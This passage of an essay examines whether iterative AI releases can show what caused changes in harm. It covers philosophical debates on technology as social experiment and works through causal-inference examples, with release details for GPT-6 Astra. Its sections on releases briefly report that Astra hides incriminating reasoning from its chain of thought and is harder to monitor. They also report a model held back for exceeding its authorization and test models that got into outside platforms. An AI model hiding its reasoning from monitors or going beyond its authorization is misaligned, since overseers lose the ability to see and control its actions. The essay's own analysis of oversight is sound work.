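# When every release changes the treatment: confounding in the iterative deployment of AI

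## What iterative deployment is and what changes with each release

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps, to learn from real use before the next release. OpenAI uses the term for its own policy, and its rivals work in much the same way. They release a model, watch how people use it, and release another a few weeks or months later. OpenAI defends the practice largely on safety grounds. But to learn from one release, a developer has to compare it with another, and the model, the protections around it, the people who use it and the society they live in all change between the two. If harm rises or falls after a release, it is hard to tell which of these changes caused it.

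### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, describes two ways AI might progress. In the first, systems solve toy problems until a sudden jump lets them change the world. Developers would then have little to practice on, and would do best to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. In the second, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do the range of mental work a person can) is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. OpenAI now holds the second view, and argues that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system".

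OpenAI expects releasing AI in steps to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, to "give society time to adapt to changes", and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The last two could happen even if a developer learned nothing from its releases. The first is a claim about evidence. OpenAI says that real use reveals threats and that this knowledge "guides the research for the next generation of safety measures", but it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

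The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses, then published it in stages, from the smallest model to the largest. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had accused it of rewriting that history by presenting GPT-2 as a product of the older view. He considers the release fully consistent with iterative deployment.

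*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) bases a newer version of the argument on a case from inside the company. OpenAI had given a limited number of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests, worked on the model's alignment (the fit between its behavior and what people intend), added monitoring of whole task histories, and gave users a better view of the model's work and more control over it. OpenAI counts the episode in favor of iterative deployment. The episode is persuasive evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, but it is weaker evidence for any particular repair, because OpenAI made all the repairs before restoring access.

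### One round: GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Each release in the series consists of a model and the safeguards and access rules it ships with. Safeguards are protections around the model, such as classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless), monitors and account bans. Two releases can share a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the two products are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is open only to customers in Anthropic's trusted access programs.

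OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, on September 3, 2026, and documented the change at length in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a launch.

The model itself changed in several ways at once, some pushing toward more harm and others toward less. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability: with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a security company that tested both models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra harder against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, with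 the production safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59.0%. This somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, since OpenAI had the prompts written to defeat earlier models. Astra is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

Sol already had several layers of safeguards. The GPT-5.6 card describes systems that stop unsafe answers during generation, scans of certain conversations, and automated checks for unsafe patterns across many conversations. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions while it works for a customer, and can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be going beyond its instructions. OpenAI also now applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk.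 Some older classifiers had to change with the model because they monitor its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI retrains these classifiers for each one. For this layer, at least, a developer cannot test the new model behind the old safeguards.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested both packages with safeguards on. Astra's package refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol's, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures don't separate the model's contribution to either change from that of its surroundings.

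Access rules can matter more than the model does. Through its Daybreak program OpenAI offers vetted security workers a more permissive configuration, Daybreak Blue. The company measured how often each model completed requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that an attacker could use a given flaw:

| Model | Without Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
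| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |

Changing the model moves the figure by two or three percentage points, while changing the access tier moves it by 85 or more. OpenAI could separate the two effects because it ran all four combinations of model and tier on the same test. Data from ordinary use seldom include all four in comparable form.

The user base grew almost at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak program had Astra at launch, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. A day later it was reaching Business customers and Pro subscribers, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). On October 7 OpenAI began a global rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT, with a new interface. A bank's security team and a teenager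 ask a chatbot for different things. Harmful requests per 100,000 conversations could therefore rise over such a period even if nobody changed the model or its safeguards, especially because OpenAI had picked the first users for their trustworthiness.

The setting also changes. This is the society around the system, including laws, news, rival products, attackers' methods and public habits. Astra arrived after a summer of security incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into outside platforms. On launch day the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Events like these can change the outcome by themselves. News about AI hacking may attract attackers or make ordinary users more careful, and quite possibly does both. An attacker whom one company turns away can also try another, in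 which case harm involving the first company's product falls while total harm stays the same.

### How long a version lasts

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorization, and it briefly paused training of its most capable systems. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, a launch covered in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Counting from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI launched language models five times in 75 days, or once every nineteen days on average. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic introduced a new Claude Haiku in October and new, cheaper Fable and Mythos models on November 9. A drug company, by contrast,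 tests one fixed compound in trials that can last years.

The launch of GPT-6 Sol changed fewer things than the others. OpenAI gave it the same set of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of the model, although the setting had still changed. The November release changed more at once. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries after seeing them resist jailbreaks less well, and that it tightened access to the more permissive configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models also need fewer output tokens (the units of text a model produces), which lets customers get more done within their usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If harmful use then stayed level, these changes may have mattered little, or the weaker resistance to jailbreaks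 and the stricter refusal boundaries may have cancelled each other out.

The deployed system also changes within a release. A version is one exact configuration of model, system prompt and safeguards. The system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon, and a single release may go through many versions. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch. It reserves the right to keep changing the thresholds at which it acts against accounts, and it patches new jailbreaks as testers find them. In late September it also added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so the same model was used for a different kind of work.

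The way models are measured also changes between releases. OpenAI cautions readers generally not to compare scores from older cards directly with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly.

A version stays the same until someone changes it. Today's chatbots mostly stop learning after training, and conversations do not alter the model's parameters. A model that learned continually from use would change even between releases. Tuesday's model would differ from Monday's, partly because of what Monday's users had typed, and testers could study only snapshots, each out of date by the time the results came in.

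### Terms for cause and effect

Suppose a developer adds a classifier to a chatbot to block requests for phishing emails, the fake messages thieves use to steal passwords. Statisticians and medical researchers would call the classifier the *treatment*, which is whatever an experiment applies to its subjects to see its effect. The *outcome* is what the researcher measures afterward, such as the number of phishing emails the chatbot writes per 100,000 conversations.

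The choice of outcome matters when comparing releases. In a post from the GPT-4 period, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This figure compares how the two models answer. The amount of disallowed content people actually obtained would also depend on who was asking, how often, and what other safeguards were in place.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same. Here, it is the number of phishing emails that the same users would have obtained in the same week without the classifier. Nobody can observe it, since the week happens only once. A *control group* approximates it, such as a randomly chosen tenth of users whose conversations run without the classifier during that week. Last month's users are a worse comparison, because the model and the news may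 have been different then.

*Confounding* occurs when two causes change together and their effects get mixed. If the developer ships the classifier on the same day as a new model that refuses more often, either one could have caused a drop in phishing emails.

*Internal validity* is how far a study justifies the claim that the treatment caused the observed difference. It is high if users were randomly assigned the classifier, and low if the developer switched it on only for accounts already under suspicion. *External validity* is how far the result holds for other versions, people, places or times. For example, a classifier that halved phishing on one model may catch much less on a successor that writes subtler prose. OpenAI concedes this point with the phrase "useful but not definitive". Rapid releases threaten external validity even when a study is otherwise excellent, because the version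 studied may be gone before anyone can act on the findings.

People dispute whether a series of releases counts as an experiment, but a developer who wants to learn from the releases needs to answer counterfactual questions either way. To find out what caused a harm, the developer needs to know whether it would have happened with the old model, or with the new model under the old access rules. If the harm subsides after the developer responds, finding out whether the fix worked requires knowing whether the harm would have subsided anyway.

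## Whether a series of releases counts as an experiment

OpenAI promises to learn from each release, an idea with a long history. Since the 1980s, philosophers and sociologists have described the introduction of new technologies as experiments on society, partly to show how little anyone knows beforehand and partly to ask what the experimenters owe the people they experiment on. Other philosophers object that an experiment requires control, and that nobody has enough control over a technology that its makers keep redesigning while the public uses it. If they are right, a developer may learn a lot from its releases without finding out what caused a harm or whether a fix worked.

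### Society as a laboratory

In *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger called engineering a form of social experimentation. Engineers cannot fully predict what a new product will do to society, and Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the main ethical test for trying it out. Van de Poel (2015) points out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that this test is hard to apply. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, each of those people would hold a veto, and the information they need to consent may not exist yet.

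*Society as a laboratory*, by the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994), starts from a 17th-century bargain in which society lets scientists make mistakes freely as long as the mistakes stay inside the laboratory. When engineers can test a technology only by operating it in the world, as with a nuclear power plant or a new pesticide, the public bears the risk of scientific error.

One of Krohn and Weyer's cases is Aegis, a US Navy system for defending ships against many attackers at once. Its designers had prepared it for Soviet weapons, and fighting with Libya in 1986 revealed that the software could not identify Libya's Allied-made missiles. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's data tapes showed the plane climbing, but its combat information center had reported it descending. Investigators concluded that the system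 had worked properly and blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer consider this conclusion shaky, because a badly designed interface between crew and machine is also a human error, made by the designers. Real use had exposed a failure that no test had caught, and people still disagreed about its cause.

Before calling a social change an experiment, Krohn and Weyer look for stated hypotheses about what will happen, a situation that can test them, and an organized research process with ties to scientific institutions. The test situation has to include known surrounding conditions, "controlled variation of parameters" and arrangements for observing the effects. They concede that researchers lose some or all of this control when they leave the laboratory. If there is no organized research process, though, they prefer to speak of hazardous evolutionary change.

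AI developers have research staff and elaborate ways of observing how people use their products, but controlled variation is harder to find. OpenAI came fairly close to it with GPT-6 Sol, but not with GPT-6.2. Stated hypotheses also matter. Brian Wynne, another sociologist, had objected that the assumptions supposedly under test in such cases usually go unstated, so nobody can learn from the result. Krohn and Weyer answered that most of their cases had a well-defined research design. A developer who says only that it will learn from real use cannot yet give that answer.

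### Van de Poel's conditions for learning

Van de Poel's case for experimenting begins with David Collingridge's dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Many scholars respond by trying to predict better. Van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust, which is very close to OpenAI's reasoning.

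He then asks when such an experiment is morally acceptable. Working from three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule), he arrives at sixteen conditions. Several concern consent, fairness and compensation. Four bear on learning:

- **Monitoring:** someone must track data and risks, while respecting privacy.
- **Willingness to adapt or stop:** those in charge must be able and prepared to change the experiment or end it if harm occurs.
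- **Deliberate scaling up:** use should grow in steps, to avoid large-scale harm and to improve learning.
- **Clear responsibilities:** everyone should know who sets up, monitors, evaluates, adapts and stops the experiment.

OpenAI has an example under each of the first three headings: its scans of conversations, its pause on the model for long-running tasks, and its release of GPT-6 Astra to vetted organizations first. Responsibilities are less clear when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third has the users.

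Krohn and Weyer's account of dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product of some herbicides, illustrates what can go wrong. The German manufacturer Boehringer traced its workers' skin disease to dioxin, changed its production process to reduce it, and in 1957 informed other manufacturers worldwide. At the American company Dow, staff filed the letter and forgot it. Manufacturers kept expanding production by the old method. Boehringer had found the cause and a fix, but no one had the job of making sure that others adopted the fix.

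The medical codes require qualified experimenters and scientifically sound methods. Van de Poel thinks neither requirement carries over unchanged to new technology, because companies, engineers, governments and users all help bring it into society, with no single trained experimenter among them. This is the difference between his framework and the codes that matters most for confounding. He still thinks society should learn something in return for the risk, but he accepts "a kind of trial-and-error learning about an on-going intervention" in place of hypothesis testing.

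This makes van de Poel's framework usable for technologies that no one could put through a clinical trial, but it also lets in much weak evidence. Trial and error works well when errors are easy to see and little else changes between attempts. If a developer tightens a classifier and phishing falls, the developer will naturally keep the tighter classifier, whether or not it contributed to the fall. The framework's conditions can also conflict, because adapting quickly protects people from harm but changes what the monitors were measuring. Van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a developer facing a serious harm may be right to change everything at once and give up the cleaner comparison, though it should admit doing so.

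### Kroes's argument from control

The philosopher Peter Kroes doubts that these are experiments, at least in the sense that natural and social scientists use. His argument in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (Kroes, 2015) depends on what an experimenter has to control.

People run an experiment to find out how a certain kind of system behaves under certain conditions. The experimenter may design the system beforehand and then vary the conditions acting on it, but it has to remain the same kind of system while the experiment runs. Otherwise the results describe several different systems without showing which result belongs to which.

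It follows that an experimenter who changes the system has either ended the experiment or started a new one. Kroes does not say exactly how much change is enough. Correcting a spelling mistake in a chatbot's system prompt presumably isn't enough, and replacing the model certainly is. Making the chatbot refuse more requests falls somewhere in between, though it could easily affect the harm a researcher wants to measure.

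Kroes adds a premise about socio-technical systems, which depend on people and institutions as much as on hardware. His main example is an electric power supply, which needs laws, billing and human operators as well as cables. In a traditional experiment, the experimenter intervenes from outside the system, but no one controls a power system from outside. Its operators may strike or depart from their instructions, and various groups try to redesign parts of it from within. They may not even agree on where the system ends and its environment begins.

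A product that changes every few weeks is hard to experiment on, whether the system being studied is defined narrowly or broadly. If the system is just the model and its safeguards, it may not stay the same for long. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol, so an experiment on GPT-6 Sol as the current product would have lasted a week, and less if OpenAI adjusted a safeguard in that time. If the system also includes users, attackers and rival companies, it lasts longer, but the developer is part of it. The developer changes its safeguards in response to attackers, who change their methods in response to the safeguards.

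The premise about standing outside is weaker for chatbots than for power grids, because a developer can send a random tenth of its conversations through a different classifier without asking an operator to follow a protocol. Its users are still free to do as they like, but so are the subjects of ordinary social experiments, and Kroes acknowledges that those subjects may behave differently because they know someone is watching. The premise about keeping the system the same is a stronger objection to counting a series of releases as an experiment. It is also the one that a developer could choose to satisfy, by leaving a version unchanged for long enough to study it.

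Kroes ends with an alternative from the political scientist Christopher Ansell. In a "design experiment", practitioners accept that the world is messy and refine an intervention through repeated cycles of redesign. That description fits iterative deployment rather well. Ansell grants that the method gives up the powerful verification of controlled experiments. Kroes goes further and argues that once practitioners redesign the system midway, it is "no longer clear what is learned about what".

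### Replies to the argument

One way to answer Kroes is to loosen the idea of control. Schiaffonati (2015), in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, considers robots that search disaster sites for victims. A robot designed to avoid obstacles with straight edges may meet a round one, or its wheels may slip on an unfamiliar surface. Its engineers couldn't have listed every relevant factor beforehand. Schiaffonati calls such trials *explorative experiments* and says the experimenters exercise part of their control after putting the robot into its environment. They choose which questions to explore, organize the robot's behavior for the trial, and measure and explain what happens. She insists on this much control because, on van de Poel's looser view, an intervention and an aim to learn are enough for an experiment.

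Schiaffonati's account suits the discovery of unexpected failures, such as those that OpenAI's staff found in the model for long-running tasks. But she says that explorative experiments do not test hypotheses but help people find ones worth testing. Careful measurement after a release can establish that phishing fell by half, but not how much each of the changes released together contributed. Control after the fact therefore allows practical learning, but it gives causal knowledge only when someone follows up with a test that varies one thing at a time.

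Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, offers a defense that seems more promising. He distinguishes *epistemic* experiments, which aim to discover how the world works, from *directly action-guiding* ones, which aim to discover whether an action achieves a goal. An experiment is action-guiding if people want the outcome it seeks and might use the same intervention outside the experiment to get it. A clinical trial of a painkiller qualifies. The justification is that the way to learn whether doing X achieves Y is to "do X and find out whether Y occurs", which doesn't require understanding why the painkiller works. By the same reasoning, a developer might not need to understand why its latest release is less harmful, so long as it is.

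Hansson's examples of experiments compare two things under the same conditions. To find the faster of two electric water boilers, he fills both with the same amount of water at the same temperature and starts them together. The Mende farmers of Sierra Leone, whom he also mentions, plant two kinds of seed in adjacent rows and compare the output. A developer who compares September's release with November's is closer to a farmer who plants one seed this year and another the next, in a different field. Hansson also defines experiments as repeatable, and a developer cannot repeat the September release under the same conditions.

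Even a fair comparison of two whole releases would answer only a limited question. Suppose a developer randomly assigned users to the old package or the new one, and the new one produced less harm. The developer could then justify switching to the new package without knowing which part of it helped. But it would need to know that a few weeks later, when it kept the new package's classifier and replaced its model. A doctor who will prescribe the same pill next year has much less need to know how it works.

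Hansson gives another example, which favors learning from one product to the next. The builders of Gothic cathedrals made the pillars of each new church somewhat slimmer than those of the last, and used signs such as cracks in the mortar to see where a structure needed more support. They had no control group, but the method worked because a crack appears near the weakness that causes it, and because stone doesn't adapt when builders add a buttress. Some failures of AI systems can also be located. A transcript may show exactly which prompt defeated a safeguard, and the developer can try that prompt again after a repair. A rise in fraud across millions of conversations can't be located this way, and fraudsters change their behavior in response to new safeguards.

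One could also reply by accepting Kroes's premises. If changing the system starts a new experiment, perhaps a series of releases is many short experiments, each with its own fixed version. Krohn and Weyer count products that engineers improve "from type to type" among their real-life experiments. On this reading, more releases would mean more experiments, and frequent change doesn't prevent learning.

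While a version stays fixed, a developer can run a proper experiment within it by giving a safeguard to some users and not others. Releasing a version to everyone and recording what happens yields only one result for one version in one period, with no comparison group. Comparing periods mixes the effect of the new version with the effects of everything else that changed between them. Forty such results are more informative than two only if the changes vary independently enough to separate their effects, and developers usually choose their changes for other reasons. Short experiments also miss slow harms. Scientists learned only gradually that the insecticide DDT builds up in body fat and groundwater. If a chatbot slowly made its users more dependent on it, a nineteen-day study would not reveal much.

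### Research with language models outside the laboratory

The dispute so far concerns technology in general. *LLMs beyond the lab* (Mollen, 2025) is about language models, but it focuses on research that people carry out with them in places such as schools and government offices, and expressly sets aside the idea of technology as a social experiment.

Mollen gives several reasons why laboratory tests cannot replace research in real settings. A standard set of test questions covers only the capabilities its writers thought of. It may not reproduce real conditions, or may not measure what it is meant to measure when the subject is something like fairness. It also cannot measure effects on society, such as lost jobs. Research in real settings can show how a model performs with actual users, which model suits a task best, and what rules an institution needs for using it.

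Some of this research includes a proper comparison. Mollen cites work by Heiding and colleagues (2023), whose test on 112 Harvard students compared phishing emails written by people, by language models, and by both together. But he says real-world research often lacks randomization, control groups or isolated variables. The researchers want to keep the setting natural, and may care more about making the technology work there than about testing a hypothesis. They accept lower internal validity in the hope of higher external validity. With rapid releases they can lose both, since a school may be using a different model by the next term.

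Mollen also doubts that finding a harm leads reliably to a fix, because developers can't redesign a language model after one bad outcome as they might redesign a toaster, and an institution that only pays for access can't change the model at all. This is somewhat too pessimistic about developers, who can add monitors and patch known jailbreaks without retraining. But each patch creates a new version, and it still has to be shown that the patch reduced harm in real use.

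The knowledge may also stay private. Mollen notes that companies increasingly hold the data on how their systems perform and have commercial reasons not to share it, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce a result. The Declaration of Helsinki requires medical researchers to register their studies in a public database and publish the outcomes. Van de Poel lists both requirements, but none of his sixteen conditions corresponds to either. This omission matters for AI releases because a developer that registered its expectations before a launch would find it harder to choose afterward whichever explanation made its safeguards look best.

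### Learning as a justification for risk

Mollen reports that the philosopher Martin Peterson regards the framing of technology as a social experiment as essentially irrelevant, and that others think it stretches the concept of an experiment until it has no analytical value. Peterson's view has considerable merit, because a phishing victim loses the same money whether or not the developer called its release an experiment.

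Calling a policy an experiment can also make it seem informative when very little can be learned from it. Hansson gives the example of the Israeli transport ministry, which raised the speed limit between cities from 90 to 100 kilometers per hour in 1993, and to 110 in 1995. The director of the Road Safety Authority announced this as an "experiment", but it had no study design, no principles for evaluation and no cut-off point for stopping early. Physicians asked for the kind of ethical review that medical experiments receive, but the officials ignored them. Hansson reports that the higher speeds led to more deaths.

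Even if calling a series of releases an experiment has no moral relevance, claiming to learn from it does, because people use that claim to justify risk. Van de Poel quotes the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues, who write that "Valid science is a fundamental ethical requirement". A medical study exposes people to risk to gain knowledge. If its design cannot produce that knowledge, they bear the risk for nothing, however careful the researchers are in other ways. Van de Poel agrees that this is an ethical matter and places it under beneficence, the duty to do good.

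If a developer defends a release by what they will learn from it, the defense is weaker when the release cannot provide that knowledge, and how much weaker depends on the knowledge promised. Releases can reveal unforeseen failures without a control group, so the defense is reasonable if the developer promises only to find such failures. Finding out which safeguards work requires causal knowledge, and shipping several changes to everyone at once is a poor way to get it. Van de Poel's first condition also applies, since it allows experiments on society only when there are no other reasonable means of gaining the knowledge. If a test before release or a randomized comparison after it would have answered the question at less risk, the release does not meet this condition.

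However, a release may not need to be justified by what its maker learns, since most products aren't. A coding assistant that saves people hours of work benefits them even if its maker learns nothing. Van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits, since no one can calculate the balance of benefits and risks for a technology this new. Krohn and Weyer also observe that real-life experiments cannot gain legitimacy as research alone, and that people defend them by appealing to commercial and other interests. OpenAI's other two arguments are that releases spread the benefits of AI and give society time to adapt.

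I think this reply succeeds for many releases, but it doesn't address the argument for a release when the developer claimed that releasing today's model would make tomorrow's more dangerous one safer. The reply is also weaker for people who don't use the models. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still lose their savings to an email that one helped to write, and can't withdraw from the experiment by closing an account. The hours that coding assistants save other people do little to make up for that loss. The developer can mainly offer this person the prospect of safer systems later, and it can deliver them only if it learns which of its fixes work.

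## How simultaneous changes confound a comparison between releases

A developer that wants to know which of its fixes worked usually starts by comparing the harm rate before and after a release. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per stated amount of use, such as 100,000 conversations. The difference between the two rates combines the effects of everything that changed in between.

### Two of sixteen combinations

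The harm rate depends on at least four things, so it can be written as a function of them:

*H*(model, safeguards, users, setting)

If the model, safeguards, users and setting are each either old (0) or new (1), there are 16 possible combinations. The developer observes the harm rate *H*(0,0,0,0) before the release and *H*(1,1,1,1) afterward. The other 14 combinations are counterfactuals. For example, *H*(1,0,0,0) is the harm rate the new model would have had with the old safeguards, users and setting.

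On paper, one can get from the first observation to the second by changing one thing at a time:

| Step | Credited to |
|---|---|
| *H*(1,0,0,0) − *H*(0,0,0,0) | Model |
| *H*(1,1,0,0) − *H*(1,0,0,0) | Safeguards |
| *H*(1,1,1,0) − *H*(1,1,0,0) | Users |
| *H*(1,1,1,1) − *H*(1,1,1,0) | Setting |

The four steps always add up to the total change because the intermediate terms cancel. But nobody observed the three intermediate combinations, and this is only one of 24 possible orders in which to change the factors. The safeguards could have a different effect under each of the eight combinations of the other three factors.

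If each change had the same effect regardless of the others, their order wouldn't matter. But the starting rate and the four effects would still be five unknowns, and two observations couldn't determine them.

### Hidden versions of a treatment

The formula also assumes that "the new model" and "the new safeguards" each refer to one thing. Statisticians treat this as part of the *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA), which Donald Rubin formulated around 1980. Diamond's *Thoughts on SUTVA (Part II)* quotes Rubin on the two most common ways it fails. One person's treatment may affect another's outcome, or there may be "versions of each treatment varying in effectiveness".

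VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use surgery as an example. If three surgeons of unequal skill perform the same operation, a patient could have three different outcomes, depending on who operates. Versions of a treatment are a problem only when they lead to different outcomes, so they may matter for one outcome and not for another. A system prompt that makes a chatbot terser might have no effect on phishing but change how the chatbot responds to someone in despair.

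AI services have had hidden versions for years. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. Random variation is unlikely to explain changes this large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version each question twice, its two answers differed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

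*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 in October 2025 through its API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, and compared the results with an earlier test from August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as many negative behaviors as positive ones. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The results for GPT-4o, an older model, were about the same on both dates, so a change in GPT-5 is a more likely explanation than a change in the test.

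Outsiders often can't tell when such changes happen. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the same system that the company had described in its published safety evaluation. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents.

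Some changes have a published date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites an October 2026 notice in which Google says that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who finds that notice can split the data at the date of the switch. The paper found no dates for OpenAI's changes to how it serves an unchanged model, so a researcher would not know where to split the data to account for them.

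The developer has an advantage here because it can record which version handled each conversation. VanderWeele and Hernán show that a developer with these records can compare any version with any other if it adjusts for everything that affects both the version people get and the harm they suffer.

Without such records, the developer can still estimate the overall effect of a treatment, averaged over the versions people received. Besides the usual confounders, it then has to adjust for anything that affects both who gets the treatment and which version they get. A large customer's contract, for example, might provide both early access to a new release and a more permissive configuration. Assigning the release at random removes this problem. The developer can also skip this adjustment if it only wants the effect on people who received the release and the old release had just one version.

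The overall effect of a treatment with several versions always depends on how those versions were assigned during the study. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a treatment can be better than the control on average even though some version of the control, given to everyone, would produce better results than any version of the treatment. For a chatbot, the mix of versions may last only weeks. A developer might correctly conclude that September's release was safer than August's, but by October be running a configuration that hardly anyone used in September.

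*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) presents a fallback method for studies with hidden versions of a treatment. The method turns assumptions about those versions into a range of possible effects. A wide range may accurately reflect the uncertainty but give little help in choosing a safeguard, so it is better to record the versions.

### Dividing the credit between a model and its safeguards

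Even perfect records of versions don't separate the parts of a version from each other. Suppose the users and the setting stay the same, and a developer replaces its model and its safeguards on the same day. The harms per 100,000 conversations under each combination are:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 30 |
| New model | 60 | 20 |

The developer observes only the rates of 40 and 20, so it knows that the release as a whole halved the harm rate but not how much of the reduction to credit to the safeguards. If it counts the safeguards first, they lower the rate from 40 to 30, a reduction of 10. If it counts the model first, the rate rises to 60 and the safeguards then lower it to 20, a reduction of 40. The model prevents 10 harms in the first order and adds 20 in the second, so even the sign of its contribution depends on the order.

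The order matters because of *interaction*, which means the effect of one change depends on whether another has been made. If the effects added up, the new model would add 20 harms and the new safeguards would remove 10, for a rate of 50. The actual rate is 20, so the interaction lowers it by another 30. This could happen if the new model helped more readily with harmful requests, but the developer had trained the new classifier to recognize that model's answers.

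Changes in real releases also interact. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its coding assistant in April 2026 to shorten its answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but after release the instruction made the assistant worse at coding "in combination with other prompt changes".

Researchers who need to divide the credit often use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order in which the factors could change. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applies them to changes in data. In the example, the method credits the safeguards with a reduction of 25, the average of 10 and 40, and the model with an increase of 5, which together give the observed fall of 20. But the 25 is a convention rather than a measurement, because no two numbers in the table differ by 25.

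*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes Shapley values and another convention, which changes earlier causes first. A model writes an answer before a classifier checks it, so this convention would count the model first and credit the safeguards with the full 40. Neither convention makes up for missing data. The developer can't calculate the 25 without the 60 and the 30, which it never observed.

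Knowing the decision makes it easier to choose a number. A developer considering removing the new safeguards from the new model needs the 40, because harm would rise from 20 to 60. A company that still runs the old model and could add the new safeguards needs the 10, and it's hard to think of a decision for which 25 would be the right number.

### When the mix of users changes

Suppose ordinary users suffer 20 harms per 100,000 conversations, while vulnerable users, such as people in a mental health crisis, suffer 200. Vulnerable users account for 10% of conversations, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38. A new release then cuts both groups' rates by a quarter, to 15 and 150. The new overall rate depends on who is using the product by then:

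| Vulnerable share after the release | Overall rate | Change from 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.75 | −43% |
| 10% | 28.5 | −25% |
| 20% | 42 | +11% |

The release is equally good in every row. In the last row, the rate of harm fell in both groups but rose overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A developer that knew each group's share of users could recover the true reduction of 25% by applying the new rates to the old mix of users. In practice, the developer may have to guess who is vulnerable from what people write, and people may write differently to a new model.

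The number of conversations also matters. Suppose that in the first row it doubles from 100 million to 200 million. Total harms then rise from 38,000 to 43,500, even though the rate per conversation falls by 43%. Vulnerable users have 10 million conversations both before and after the release, and harms among them fall from 20,000 to 15,000. Their share of conversations halves because many ordinary users have joined, and harms among ordinary users rise from 18,000 to 28,500.

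Whether society is worse off depends on what the new users would have done without the release. The release may have reduced total harm if they would have used a more dangerous rival product, but it increased total harm if they wouldn't have used a chatbot at all.

### Campbell's rival explanations

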